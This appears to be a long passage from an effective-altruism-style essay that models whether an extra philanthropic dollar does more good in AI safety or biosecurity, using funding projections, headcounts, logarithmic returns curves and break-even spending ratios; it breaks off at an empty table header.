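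AI safety may soon receive far more money than ever before. Much of the expected wealth is in shares of AI companies, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of funding depends on two stock-market listings. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled how much might reach the field. The model starts with the wealth of Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, then estimates how much of each they could sell, how much they would give away and what share would go to work strictly on AI safety.

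In the base case, the field receives $0.41 billion in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028, and yearly funding then stays roughly flat until 2035. But the field could make good use of only about $0.92 billion of the 2028 money. Chuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast, and the result is sensitive to its assumptions. Changing the founders' combined share of Anthropic by one percentage point changes yearly funding by about $326 million, and almost all the growth comes from assuming that both sources can sell in the same year.

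The model's near-term funding estimates already look too low. It puts 2025 funding at $220 million, but Coefficient alone committed $351 million that year. In 2026, Coefficient expects to commit more than twice what the model projects for the entire field in 2027. The model's stricter definition of AI safety probably explains part of the difference, and multi-year grants may explain more. Even so, the $410 million figure is not reliable as a current count.

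Even so, the scenario shows how much the choice of year can matter. If biosecurity receives $150 million a year throughout, the gap is 2.7 using the 2027 figure and 46 using the 2028 figure. If the fields are also equally tractable, every published risk estimate favours AI safety at 2.7 and biosecurity at 46. Counting only the $0.92 billion that AI safety could absorb in 2028 gives a gap of about 6, close to today's. Biosecurity funding might not stay flat, since the OpenAI Foundation has made biological defence one of its priorities.

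### How fast a field can absorb money

The difference between $6.84 billion and $0.92 billion comes from how quickly people and organisations can put money to use. A research group needs time to hire, train and plan, and a grantmaker needs time to judge proposals. In Chuzeville's base case, about $20 billion goes unused between 2028 and 2032, and the field can first absorb its full yearly funding in 2033. The AI safety leaders' median date for AI that can do most jobs is also 2033. If both guesses are right, much of the money would come too late to help.

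Grantmakers describe similar limits today. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth. It has cut steps from its approval process and approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an April 2026 post announcing a new funding database, argues that AI safety has too few grantmakers to handle the billions of dollars coming, especially for small projects. The OpenAI Foundation, expected to give $250 million in 2026, has publicly named only three people on its AI resilience team, by Manifund's count.

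Small projects can still run short of money in the meantime. The new database's first grant round received 581 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91, but its $1 million paid for only 33. Endorsement is less demanding than a careful cost-effectiveness estimate, so the remaining projects may not have been worth funding. But the shortfall suggests that a donor who can find and judge small projects may do more good than one would expect from the field's total budget.

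Nuclear philanthropy is much further from having more money than it can use. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that a group of foundations received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and chose 12. The awards totalled $5.44 million, about half a percent of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI that year. But even with many unfunded applicants, the field might not be able to absorb a sudden tenfold increase in funding. Toma listed as an open question how well existing nuclear organisations could handle a large influx, and warned that MacArthur's exit would drive experts out of the field.

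Money should be added to S when organisations can use it, not when a donor promises it. While $20 billion is waiting to be spent, another dollar for AI safety mostly adds to the backlog, so its marginal value is lower than a formula based on $0.92 billion of spending would give. But another good grantmaker or founder is worth more than they would be without the backlog, because they can put some of that money to use.

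Money given before a large influx of funding may be unusually valuable. Coefficient Giving argues that resources received today are worth more than resources received in two years, because organisations can use the time to expand. This argument applies best to money that builds a field's capacity. A donor gains much less by being early if they pay for an experiment that any later funder would have paid for.

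### Dollars or people

For someone choosing between careers, the right measure is the staffing gap, not the spending gap. The two will differ if the fields pay different amounts per worker. One 2025 count found about 1,100 full-time workers in AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, 600 worked in technical research.

AI safety probably costs more per worker than biosecurity, because experiments on large models need expensive computing and AI companies compete for the same researchers. Coefficient Giving says it encourages its grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries. If AI safety costs $500,000 per worker and biosecurity $200,000, Coefficient's 2025 grants would support about 700 people in AI safety and 325 in biosecurity. AI safety would then have 5.4 times as much funding as biosecurity but only 2.2 times as many workers, so it would look much less crowded to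 a job-seeker than to a donor.

Headcounts, like budgets, depend on what is included. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 20,000 people work on nuclear risk, by dividing $1 billion of relevant government spending by a $50,000 salary. At $200,000 per person, including offices and equipment, the same money would pay for only 5,000 people. Three of the largest non-governmental organisations working on nuclear risk have about 70 staff between them, and 80,000 Hours guesses that another 30 people work on it within the effective altruism community. AI safety has 11 times as many staff as these two groups combined, but about a twentieth of the 20,000 estimate.

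Counting workers also treats them as interchangeable. If Tyler John is right that biosecurity mainly lacks project leaders, the relevant S for a potential project leader is the number of project leaders already in the field, which may be small even if the field has thousands of staff.

### Discounting less relevant spending

A user does not have to choose between counting a budget in full and ignoring it. Each kind of spending can have a weight between 0 and 1, according to how much a dollar of it reduces the risk compared with a dollar of well-targeted work:

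effective spending = (weight × amount), added up over every kind of spending

For example, 80,000 Hours reports that the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons spends about $19.8 billion on modernising them and $2.5 billion on non-proliferation, emergency response and counter-terrorism. A user might give the weapons spending a weight of 0, the other programmes 0.2 and private philanthropy 1. With $35 million of philanthropy, effective spending is then $535 million. If the user changes just one of these guesses, lowering the 0.2 to 0.05, the total falls to $160 million, and the ratio of the $566 million for AI to that total rises from about 1 to 3.5.

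Weapons modernisation should have a weight of 0, not a negative one, even if it makes war more likely. The danger it creates is part of the nuclear risk r, and subtracting it from S would understate the protective work the field has done.

80,000 Hours makes a larger discount of this kind for all governments together, cutting $10 billion to about $1 billion, though it says it is extremely uncertain about the figure. It also cites an estimate by its contributor Gregory Lewis that effective spending on the worst biological risks is also about $1 billion a year. Most of that comes from work that has other aims but is very useful against those risks.

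These two estimates point towards AI safety. If effective biosecurity spending is $1 billion and AI safety spending is $566 million, the ratio of AI safety to biosecurity spending is about 0.6. Even if the true biosecurity figure is only a third as large, the ratio is 1.7, still below 3. With the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026, the two ratios rise to about 1.9 and 5.6, which puts the larger one back in the range where the risk estimate matters. But the AI safety total also needs some discounting, because not every grant in it bears on existential risk.

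The tractability estimate, ε, has to be based on the same count of spending as S. Suppose biosecurity spends $50 million on targeted work with an ε of 0.1, and another $150 million on work that does nothing for existential risk. The next targeted dollar does the same good whether the user sets S at $50 million or $200 million, so a fourfold larger S needs a fourfold larger ε, here 0.4. Raising S to $200 million but leaving ε at 0.1 would understate the value of a biosecurity dollar by a factor of four. Broad spending should lower the value of the next dollar only to the extent that it has already done the work that dollar would do.

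### The running example with other counts

In the running example, $500 million for AI and $50 million for biosecurity produced a tie, with logarithmic returns and an ε of 0.1 in both fields.

Suppose a user now includes company safety teams and puts AI safety spending at $1 billion. That is 20 times biosecurity spending, while the risk from AI is still 10 times the risk from biosecurity threats. A further $1 million then reduces existential risk by about 0.002 percentage points if spent on AI safety and 0.004 if spent on biosecurity, twice as much.

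Another user keeps AI safety spending at $500 million but puts biosecurity at $1 billion by counting all spending that helps against catastrophic pandemics. The gap falls to 0.5. A further $1 million still reduces risk by 0.004 percentage points through AI safety, but by only 0.0002 through biosecurity, so AI safety is ahead by a factor of 20. Because ε is still 0.1, this user assumes that the whole $1 billion has used up opportunities that the next biosecurity dollar could otherwise have funded. If only a tenth of it has, effective spending is $100 million and the lead shrinks to a factor of 2.

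## The calculation when returns are logarithmic

The running example assumed that ε, the tractability of each field, stays at 0.1 however much people spend. A returns curve with constant ε is logarithmic. Owen Cotton-Barratt gives two arguments for this shape in a series of posts that *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014) summarises. One concerns a single problem of unknown difficulty, and the other concerns a field of problems, some cheap to solve and some very expensive.

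### A single problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, what it would cost to build an economical fusion reactor or to write down a concrete description of human values. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt contrasts these problems with giving every child a laptop. That would also be hard, but people can make a fair estimate of its cost, so the argument doesn't cover it.

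Suppose the problem has a fixed difficulty D, so that spending less than D achieves nothing and spending D solves the whole problem. If everyone knew D, the returns curve would be flat except for a single step at D. Since nobody does, each extra dollar has a small chance of being the one that reaches D, and expected returns rise smoothly. If solving the problem would eliminate a risk, the chance of having solved it is also the expected share of the risk removed, g(S).

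The shape of the curve then depends on which values of D seem likely. Cotton-Barratt suggests a test for being very unsure: no range from X to 10X should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. A simple belief that can pass this test is one that is flat on a logarithmic scale. D is then as likely to lie between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion. On a graph this belief looks like a box, with its left edge at x, the lowest plausible cost, and its right edge at y, the highest. In this box model, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is the fraction of the box to the left of z:

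chance of success = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Each doubling of z adds the same amount, ln 2 ÷ ln(y/x), which is about 7.5 percentage points if the highest plausible cost is 10,000 times the lowest. Real beliefs would look more like a smooth hump than a box, but in Cotton-Barratt's example the two rarely differ by more than a factor of two over the central range.

Now suppose people have spent z and the problem is still unsolved. D must be above z, so they can discard the part of the box below it. If p is the chance that spending y in total would be enough, the next dollar solves the problem with probability

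p ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

Multiplying this by z gives the tractability, ε = p ÷ ln(y/z), which Cotton-Barratt calls k. An ε of 0.1 corresponds to believing that 150 times present spending would have a 50% chance of solving the problem, since ln 150 is about 5. In the running example, that means a 50% chance of removing the AI risk for $75 billion, or the biological risk for $7.5 billion.

The ceiling y makes little difference because of the logarithm. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 times present spending only halves ε. The chance p matters more, because cutting it from 50% to 5% cuts ε by a factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt also includes a multiplier, θ, for cases where the box is a poor guide to the near future. People may one day travel to other stars, but the next dollar has almost no chance of getting them there, so θ for that problem is close to zero.

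Long failure can raise ε, which many people will find odd. Suppose p starts at 50% and the box covers four orders of magnitude. If spending then grows a hundredfold without success, p should fall to 33%. But only two orders of magnitude remain, so ε rises from 0.054 to 0.072. If the starting belief is instead a power law with no preferred scale, ε stays constant however long the failure lasts.

A third possibility is that failure lowers ε. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) models someone who tries one approach after another without knowing which are valid or whether the problem is easy or hard. Each failure could be due to a bad approach or a hard problem, so the solver grows more pessimistic about the problem as failures accumulate. The best strategy in the model alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. A funder who sees AI safety this way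 would lower ε as unsuccessful work accumulated, and returns would diminish faster than logarithmically.

### The fusion example and deadlines

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt uses the box model to estimate the value of an extra dollar of fusion research. If the problem has a solution, other people will probably find it eventually, so the extra dollar mainly makes the solution come sooner.

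The inputs are round guesses. The world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, and fusion power would be worth $1,000 billion a year. There is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times what it is today.

1. An extra dollar is one five-billionth of a year's research, so it would bring a solution found this year forward by one five-billionth of a year. That would be worth $1,000 billion ÷ 5 billion, or $200.
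2. The solution may come much later, when annual spending is higher and a dollar buys less time, or it may never come. If spending grows at a steady rate, allowing for this means multiplying by p ÷ ln(y/z), which is 0.5 ÷ 4.6, or about 0.11.
3. The expected benefit is therefore about $22 for each dollar spent.

The growth rate cancels out of the calculation because faster growth brings the solution sooner but also makes each dollar a smaller part of the effort. The formula leaves out the money that an earlier solution frees for other uses. Cotton-Barratt thinks this omission would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two. The other simplifications could add an error of a factor of two or three, so the $22 figure justifies little more than a closer look at fusion.

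A fusion reactor is useful whenever it arrives, whereas a method for controlling advanced AI has to arrive before the AI does. Fin Moorhouse, writing as finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, gives a version of the model that suits a deadline. Suppose the rest of the world will have spent S by then, and D lies between L and U. An additional amount a then raises the chance of success by

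ln((S + a)/S) ÷ ln(U/L)

The curve is still logarithmic, but S is now total past and future spending up to the deadline. In the running example, spending so far is $500 million on AI and $50 million on biosecurity. If those totals reach $5 billion and $200 million by the time transformative AI arrives, AI will have received 25 times as much as biosecurity. With a risk ratio of 10, a biosecurity dollar then does 2.5 times as much good as an AI dollar, whereas the two would do equal good if S counted only spending to date.

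Moorhouse wrote the post to warn against relying on a single best guess of D. Suppose the world will spend $5 billion on a problem and someone's best guess is that it needs $5.2 billion. A further $500 million then looks certain to solve it. But if D could lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, the same $500 million raises the chance of solving it by only about one percentage point. Cotton-Barratt replied that a best guess can also make work look too hopeless, because a person who thinks a problem is far out of reach may forget that it could turn out to be easier. Cotton-Barratt also noted that uncertainty about the deadline makes an earlier solution more valuable, because finishing even a month sooner might mean meeting the deadline.

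### A field with many problems

Biosecurity consists of many problems, and AI safety probably does too. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems in a field vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, with roughly as many requiring 10 to 100 units of resources as 100 to 1,000. He also assumes that harder problems are, on average, as valuable to solve as easier ones, and that no single discovery outweighs everything else.

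Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first. Solving the problems at each order of magnitude of difficulty then costs about ten times as much as solving those at the one below, and does about the same amount of good. Returns are logarithmic when each tenfold increase in cost adds the same benefit. If researchers also know how valuable each problem is, they can start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of cost. That ratio also varies by several orders of magnitude, so the same reasoning applies.

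The researchers may not know the costs or benefits of the problems, and so work on all of them at once. To see how much this matters, Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, where the easiest costs 1 unit and each of the others costs 5% more than the one before it. The table shows the factor by which marginal value falls as spending grows. The last column gives Cotton-Barratt's numbers, and the numbers for the easiest-first order follow from the same model.

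| Spending rises from | Logarithmic curve | Easiest first | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 1,000 | 5 | 4.6 | about 4 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |

Working on all the problems at once makes returns diminish more slowly, because solving one frees effort for the rest. With 200 problems instead of 100, the figure rises from 1.4 to 1.9. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this effect is common in practice, since fields usually open up more questions as they grow.

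*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an EA Forum post, examines what spread of grant opportunities would produce each returns curve if a funder took the best ones first. Returns are logarithmic if halving the minimum good per dollar that a funder accepts always doubles the amount it can spend. For example, there might be $10 million of grants that do at least 8 units of good per dollar, $20 million that do at least 4 and $40 million that do at least 2. Replying to the post, Cotton-Barratt was still drawn to the logarithmic model for research breakthroughs, but thought there could be a great many opportunities to fund mediocre research, especially if a funder advertised for them. Returns in a field like that would not be logarithmic.

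Anyone who assumes that costs spread evenly across orders of magnitude has already largely assumed logarithmic returns. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* says that a similar picture, in which people pick the low-hanging fruit first, largely "assumes the conclusion". The same post describes other ways the curve could arise. Someone who generates many proposals and keeps the best one gains, for many kinds of proposal, no more than a fixed amount from each doubling of the number generated. A planner who looks one step further ahead has to search several times as many plans, so if each step of foresight is equally useful, returns to searching are logarithmic too. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, also found rough support for logarithmic returns in data from several fields, including drug approvals.

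These derivations suit research on how to align an AI, whose difficulty is unknown, better than they suit stockpiling masks. Stockpiling is closer to handing out laptops, because the cost per mask is known and the next million cost about as much as the last. Cotra recommended biosecurity partly because so much of the work is like this, and called the problem "refreshingly tractable". So the logarithmic curve may fit biosecurity less well than AI safety.

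### The break-even rule

Marginal value is r × ε / S, where r is risk, ε is tractability and S is current spending. If two fields are equally tractable, a dollar does more good in the smaller one when the ratio of the larger field's spending to the smaller's exceeds the ratio of their risks. On a logarithmic curve ε is constant, so this break-even spending ratio stays the same however large the two fields grow.

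By Cotra's figures, the risk from AI is between 6.7 and 30 times the biological risk. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants for AI safety were 5.4 times its grants for biosecurity. Dividing the risk ratio by the spending ratio, a dollar spent on AI safety does between 1.2 and 5.6 times as much good as a dollar spent on biosecurity, if the fields are equally tractable. On these numbers, biosecurity is more neglected, but not by enough to make up for the smaller risk.

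The next table repeats the calculation with two other gaps from the previous section. The first includes the hypothetical $500 million for safety teams inside AI companies as well as Coefficient's AI grants. The second is measured in workers instead of dollars, using the hypothetical costs of $500,000 per worker in AI safety and $200,000 in biosecurity.

| What the gap compares | Gap | AI ÷ biosecurity at a risk ratio of 6.7 | AI ÷ biosecurity at a risk ratio of 30 |
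|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's 2025 grants | 5.4 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| The same grants plus company safety teams | 13 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Workers those grants could support | 2.2 | 3.1 | 14 |

The row for workers is a problem for Cotra's advice, which was about people. If biosecurity workers really are that much cheaper, the staffing gap is small, and the case for switching must depend on tractability or on a shortage of one kind of worker, such as the project leaders Tyler John describes.

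Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its biosecurity plan could halve the worst biological risks. If carrying it out took ten times present spending, biosecurity's ε on a logarithmic curve would be 0.5 ÷ ln 10, or about 0.22, compared with 0.1 for AI in the running example. An AI dollar would then be worth between 0.6 and 2.6 biosecurity dollars, so which cause came out ahead would depend on where in Cotra's range the true risks lie. If the plan took a hundred times present spending, biosecurity's ε would be about 0.11, and AI safety would stay ahead or roughly level. Cotra wrote that "bio is definitely not my lane" and gave no figure for tractability, which makes this the hardest part of the advice to check.

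### How far tractability can differ

In *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa argues that guesses about tractability should seldom overturn a ranking of causes, though in principle they could overturn any. He imagines someone who admits that cause A is 300 times larger than cause B, but defends B by saying that A might be 100 times less tractable. That claim about tractability is much stronger than it sounds if returns are logarithmic.

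Kwa's baseline is a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. For example, with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars. One doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but few problems that easy remain unfunded. Most problems worth considering are therefore within a factor of ten of the baseline's tractability.

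This limits extreme claims, but it doesn't establish whether AI safety or biosecurity has the higher marginal value. Given the 2025 gap, biosecurity would need to be only 1.2 to 5.6 times as tractable to match AI safety, which is well within a 100-fold range. In the box model, tractability differs by a factor of five if one field has a 50% chance of eventual success and the other has a 10% chance.

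One critic asked whether Kwa's argument assumed its conclusion. Kwa answered that it assumed tractability changes little as a field grows, and derived from this that tractability varies little between fields. That is fair, but the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. Another commenter imagined two equally important problems where a dollar does equal good, although one has received a thousand times less money. The less-funded problem must then be a thousand times less tractable. (The commenter said more tractable, but the formula requires less.) This is mathematically possible, and Kwa's argument only makes it unlikely, assuming both problems are solvable and have logarithmic returns.

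A commenter called Fin suggested that part of the pattern comes from how people name problems. Fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, yet nobody describes global undernourishment as a problem that is more than 90% solved. People tend to redefine problems so that they are mostly unsolved but still within reach, which makes their tractabilities look alike. Redefining a problem doesn't change the value of a dollar, since importance falls as tractability rises, but it does mean that comparing tractabilities alone reveals little.

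The freedom to redraw problems can also produce false results. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (Vaintrob 2025), a post about back-of-the-envelope calculations like these, describes a "cause-stuffing pump". An analyst starts with a project to vaccinate 100 people, then redefines the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important and almost as neglected as before. If the analyst assumes that tractability can fall by at most a factor of 100, the project looks ten times better, although the money still goes to the same 100 people.

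Similarly, someone who counts everything AI might do to the long-run future toward AI's importance, but leaves ε at 0.1, is assuming that present safety work will remove the same share of this much larger problem. Vaintrob recommends counting only the part of a problem that the work in question can affect. Vaintrob thinks that even unlimited spending on technical alignment research could not bring the risk from rogue AI agents close to zero.

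Kwa's argument is weakest for fields that hardly exist yet. One commenter had investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisations to fund. A donor might pay to create some, but the commenter doubted that the returns would be logarithmic. The commenter also pointed out that a field may be empty for a reason, such as rules that stop foreign donors from paying for work on air pollution in China. Biosecurity is well past this stage, since it had received more than $150 million from one funder by September 2026.

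The last disagreement was over how much to infer from failure. The example was a high-school student who had spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without solving it. One commenter thought the chance of success in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, even if the problem looked very hard, because the student might find a trick. Another thought less than 1% was reasonable if the student had tried every tool they knew and could not learn new ones. The first then admitted to wavering. The sceptic estimated that AI alignment had already taken about 100,000 hours of research without a consensus on a solution, and counted that as evidence of intractability. The reply was that an academic field can learn new material, so it is less likely to get stuck than one student. This seems right, but it doesn't give a value for ε.

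### Large grants and whole budgets

The break-even rule applies to one more dollar. A large grant moves a field along its curve, and a small field moves much further than a large one. On a logarithmic curve, a grant of G removes

r × ε × ln((S + G)/S)

In the running example, the first dollar does equal good in either field, but a $100 million grant does more good in AI safety. The grant would raise AI safety spending from $500 million to $600 million, or biosecurity spending from $50 million to $150 million. By the last dollar, marginal value would fall by a sixth in AI safety and by two thirds in biosecurity. Leaving out ε, which is the same for both, the AI safety grant scores 20 × ln 1.2 = 3.6 and the biosecurity grant scores 2 × ln 3 = 2.2. With ε at 0.1, the grants would reduce existential risk by 0.36 and 0.22 percentage points respectively.

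Grant size can reverse a ranking. If AI safety already has $1 billion, the next dollar does twice as much good in biosecurity as in AI safety. This advantage shrinks as the grant grows, and a grant of about $150 million does equal good in either field. A $1 million grant therefore does more good in biosecurity, while a $300 million grant that must go to a single field does more good in AI safety.

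A donor with that much money would usually do better to divide it. The rule for dividing a budget is to keep funding whichever field has the higher marginal value until the two are equal. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes this principle of equalising marginal returns as one of the two main frameworks behind Open Philanthropy's giving to global health and wellbeing. With logarithmic returns it takes a simple form. Marginal values are equal when

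total AI spending ÷ total biosecurity spending = (r × ε for AI) ÷ (r × ε for biosecurity)

The totals include what other people spend. In the tied example, the right-hand side is 10 and the fields already stand at 10 to 1, so a $100 million budget should be split into $91 million for AI safety and $9 million for biosecurity. This removes less than 1% more risk than giving everything to AI safety. If AI safety instead starts with $1 billion, the first $50 million of a $150 million budget should go to biosecurity, which brings the fields to 10 to 1, and the remaining $100 million should be split 91 to 9 as before. This removes 18% more risk than giving the whole $150 million to either field.

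Coefficient Giving committed $416 million to AI safety and biosecurity in 2025, of which $65 million went to biosecurity. If the two fields were equally tractable and had no other funders, the best amount for biosecurity under Cotra's risk ratios would be between $13 million and $54 million. Coefficient Giving gave biosecurity more than this simple rule recommends, which would make sense if its staff think biosecurity is more tractable than AI safety, or if they expect other donors to fund more of the AI work.

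The calculation so far adds the two risks together, which is slightly wrong because preventing a pandemic from destroying humanity is worth less if AI would have destroyed it anyway. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding both is the product 80% × 98%. Under the rule in *When causes multiply* for such cases, the best split of resources matches the ratio of the fields' output elasticities. An output elasticity is the percentage by which the overall result improves when spending on one field rises by 1%. Here the elasticities are 0.025 for AI and 0.002 for biosecurity, so the best ratio is about 12 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the risk estimates.

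### Where the derivation fails

Both derivations assume that costs are unknown, so they can fail when a cost is known. Cotton-Barratt describes a project with one part of unknown difficulty and another that will certainly cost 1,000 units. Spending less than 1,000 has no chance of success, even if the logarithmic curve implies otherwise. The opposite case is a problem with a known but slow solution that costs 100,000 units. Nobody is sure whether a cheaper method exists, so returns are roughly logarithmic at first, but further spending becomes much more valuable as the total approaches 100,000, because success is then almost certain.

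Some problems have no workable approach. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that physicists at Bell Labs ignored time travel, teleportation and antigravity because they had no way to begin. A small budget for such a problem doesn't mean that the next dollar would do much good. Cotra's remark that straightforward work is hard to find in AI, especially outside technical research, is a mild version of this worry. It would justify a lower ε for the parts of AI safety where people can't say what they would do with the money.

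A subtler failure comes from multiplying averages. Moorhouse describes a box that is equally likely to hold a nearly impossible puzzle with a $1,000 prize or a trivial one with a $1 prize. Multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of success (about a half) gives $250, but an hour spent on the puzzle earns only about $1 on average. AI risk may be similar, because it is highest if alignment is very hard. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 38% with an ε of 0.05 or 2% with an ε of 0.15. The averages are 20% and 0.1, as in the running example, and their product is 0.020. But the average of the two products is only 0.011, so multiplying the averages nearly doubles the apparent value of AI work. Anyone who believes that high risk and low tractability go together should calculate r × ε separately for each case and then average the results.

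The logarithmic curve also fails when a field is just starting and when its work is finished. It implies that the first dollar does infinite good, and that spending still produces progress after researchers have solved every problem. In Cotton-Barratt's field of 100 problems, all the work is done after about 2,600 units of spending. Near the start, raising spending from 1 unit to 20 cuts marginal value by about half, because the first few problems all cost nearly the same. Logarithmic returns would cut it by a factor of 20.

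When researchers solve the easiest problems first, marginal value in Cotton-Barratt's model falls as 1/(S + 20) instead of 1/S, so extra funding for a small field does less good than its budget alone would suggest. If the AI safety and biosecurity curves have the same form, with $50 million in place of the 20 units, the two fields in the running example are no longer tied. Adding $50 million to their budgets of $500 million and $50 million gives $550 million and $100 million, which reduces the ratio between them from 10 to 5.5. An extra dollar for AI safety then does 1.8 times as much good as an extra dollar for biosecurity.

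## When returns diminish faster or slower than logarithmically

On a logarithmic curve, the next dollar loses half its value each time a field's spending doubles. Its value could also fall more slowly or faster than that. The returns exponent, η, measures how fast:

marginal value = r × c × S^(−η)

Here r is the size of the risk, S is spending so far and c is a constant. If η is 1, returns are logarithmic and c is the tractability ε. If η is 0, returns are linear. Doubling spending cuts marginal value by 29% if η is 0.5 and by 75% if η is 2.

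### The break-even gap

Suppose AI safety and biosecurity share the same c and the same η. A further dollar does equal good in both when r × S^(−η) is the same for each field. Rearranging this gives (spending gap)^η = risk ratio, so

break-even gap = (risk ratio)^(1/η)

The table applies the formula to a risk ratio of 10 and to the ends of Cotra's range, 6.7 and 30. The last column uses Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, in which AI safety received 5.4 times as much as biosecurity.

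| η | Break-even gap at a risk ratio of 10 | At 6.7 | At 30 | AI dollar ÷ biosecurity dollar (risk ratio 10, gap 5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | none | none | none | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 44 | 900 | 4.3 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 10 | 6.7 | 30 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 0.3 |

The break-even gap is much more sensitive to changes in the exponent η when η is low. With a risk ratio of 10, halving η from 1 to 0.5 raises the gap from 10 to 100, whereas doubling η from 1 to 2 lowers the gap only to 3.2.

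With linear returns, no funding gap is wide enough to favor biosecurity, because an AI dollar does ten times as much good as a biosecurity dollar whether biosecurity has $50 million or $50. A biosecurity dollar could do more good only if biosecurity had a larger c, meaning that each of its dollars removes a larger share of its risk. If its c is k times that of AI safety, the risk ratio in the formula is divided by k, so under linear returns k would have to be above 10.

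A user who already knows the spending gap can turn the formula round and ask how fast returns must diminish for the smaller field to win:

η needed = ln(risk ratio) ÷ ln(spending gap)

At a gap of 5.4, Cotra's lowest risk ratio requires an η above 1.1, and the highest requires an η above 2.0. In Ord's estimates, AI risk is only 3 times the risk from engineered pandemics, so an η above about 0.65 is enough.

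An exponent η above 1 also caps the share of the risk that extra money can ever remove, at ε ÷ (η − 1), where ε is tractability at present spending. If ε is 0.1, the cap is 20% at η = 1.5 and 10% at η = 2. Snyder-Beattie's team thinks its plan could halve the worst biological risks, which is inconsistent with biosecurity having an ε of 0.1 and an η of 2. If η is 1 or less, the curve never levels off, so it implies that enough money would remove more than the whole risk.

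The shared constant is a strong assumption. It means that biosecurity today works as AI safety did when AI safety was the same size. Tractability is then c × S^(1−η), so it depends on a field's size unless returns are logarithmic. In the running example, an η of 0.5 would make AI safety 3.2 times as tractable as biosecurity, because it has ten times the spending. If ε is instead estimated separately for each field at its present size, the value of the next dollar is r × ε / S, and η affects only how quickly that value falls as more money arrives.

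### What the data on research show

There appear to be no published estimates of η for AI safety or biosecurity, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of research and from simulations.

When researchers in Cotton-Barratt's simulated field work on all 100 problems at once, marginal value falls by a factor of 1.4 as spending doubles, which corresponds to an η of about 0.5. But they have solved 81 of the problems by the end of that doubling, so the field is nearly finished. With 200 problems, η is about 0.9, and this case is probably closer to that of a young field.

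Cotton-Barratt found support for logarithmic returns in data on drug approvals, quality of life, historical research progress and experience curves. An experience curve plots the cost of making one unit of a product against the total number made so far. Typically, each doubling of the total cuts the unit cost by about the same percentage. Returns are logarithmic if progress is measured by percentage cuts in cost. If progress is measured by dollars saved per unit, returns diminish faster, because each cut applies to a smaller cost. For a product that gets 20% cheaper with each doubling, η is 1 by the first measure and 1.3 by the second.

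The same problem affects the best-known data on research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied computer chips, crops, medicine and company sales in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They usually defined research productivity as the percentage growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the number of researchers the budget could hire. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Doubling chip density every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

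Someone trying to save lives or reduce a risk cares about absolute gains, and in absolute terms chip researchers became far more productive. Transistor density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so the average researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as the average researcher in 1971.

The model that Bloom and colleagues use shows how much depends on the choice. In it, the growth rate of a technology A is proportional to A^(−β) × research effort, where a higher β means that percentage growth gets harder more quickly. Adding up effort over time makes A proportional to total effort raised to the power 1/β. Two results follow:

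- If the gains that count are percentages, η is 1, whatever β is.
- If the gains that count are absolute, η is 1 − 1/β.

Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4 for the US economy, so η for absolute gains is about 0.7. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, η is between 0.6 and 0.9, excluding one measure of cotton research under which productivity rose. For chips, β is 0.2, which makes η negative, so each further unit of research achieved more than the one before.

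Existential risk further complicates the choice of exponent because people want to reduce it, like the cost on an experience curve. If each doubling of spending, S, cuts the remaining risk by 7%, the risk is proportional to S^(−0.1) and η is 1.1. The right exponent therefore depends on how much better methods reduce risk, which nobody has measured for AI or pandemics.

The medical data are closer to what an altruist wants, because Bloom and colleagues measured years of life saved in absolute terms. They measured effort by counting scientific publications or, more narrowly, only those on clinical trials. The table converts their figures into exponents by dividing the logarithm of the fall in productivity by the logarithm of the rise in effort. This treats growth in yearly effort as a stand-in for growth in total effort.

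| Disease and measure of effort | Rise in effort | Fall in life-years saved per unit of effort | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|
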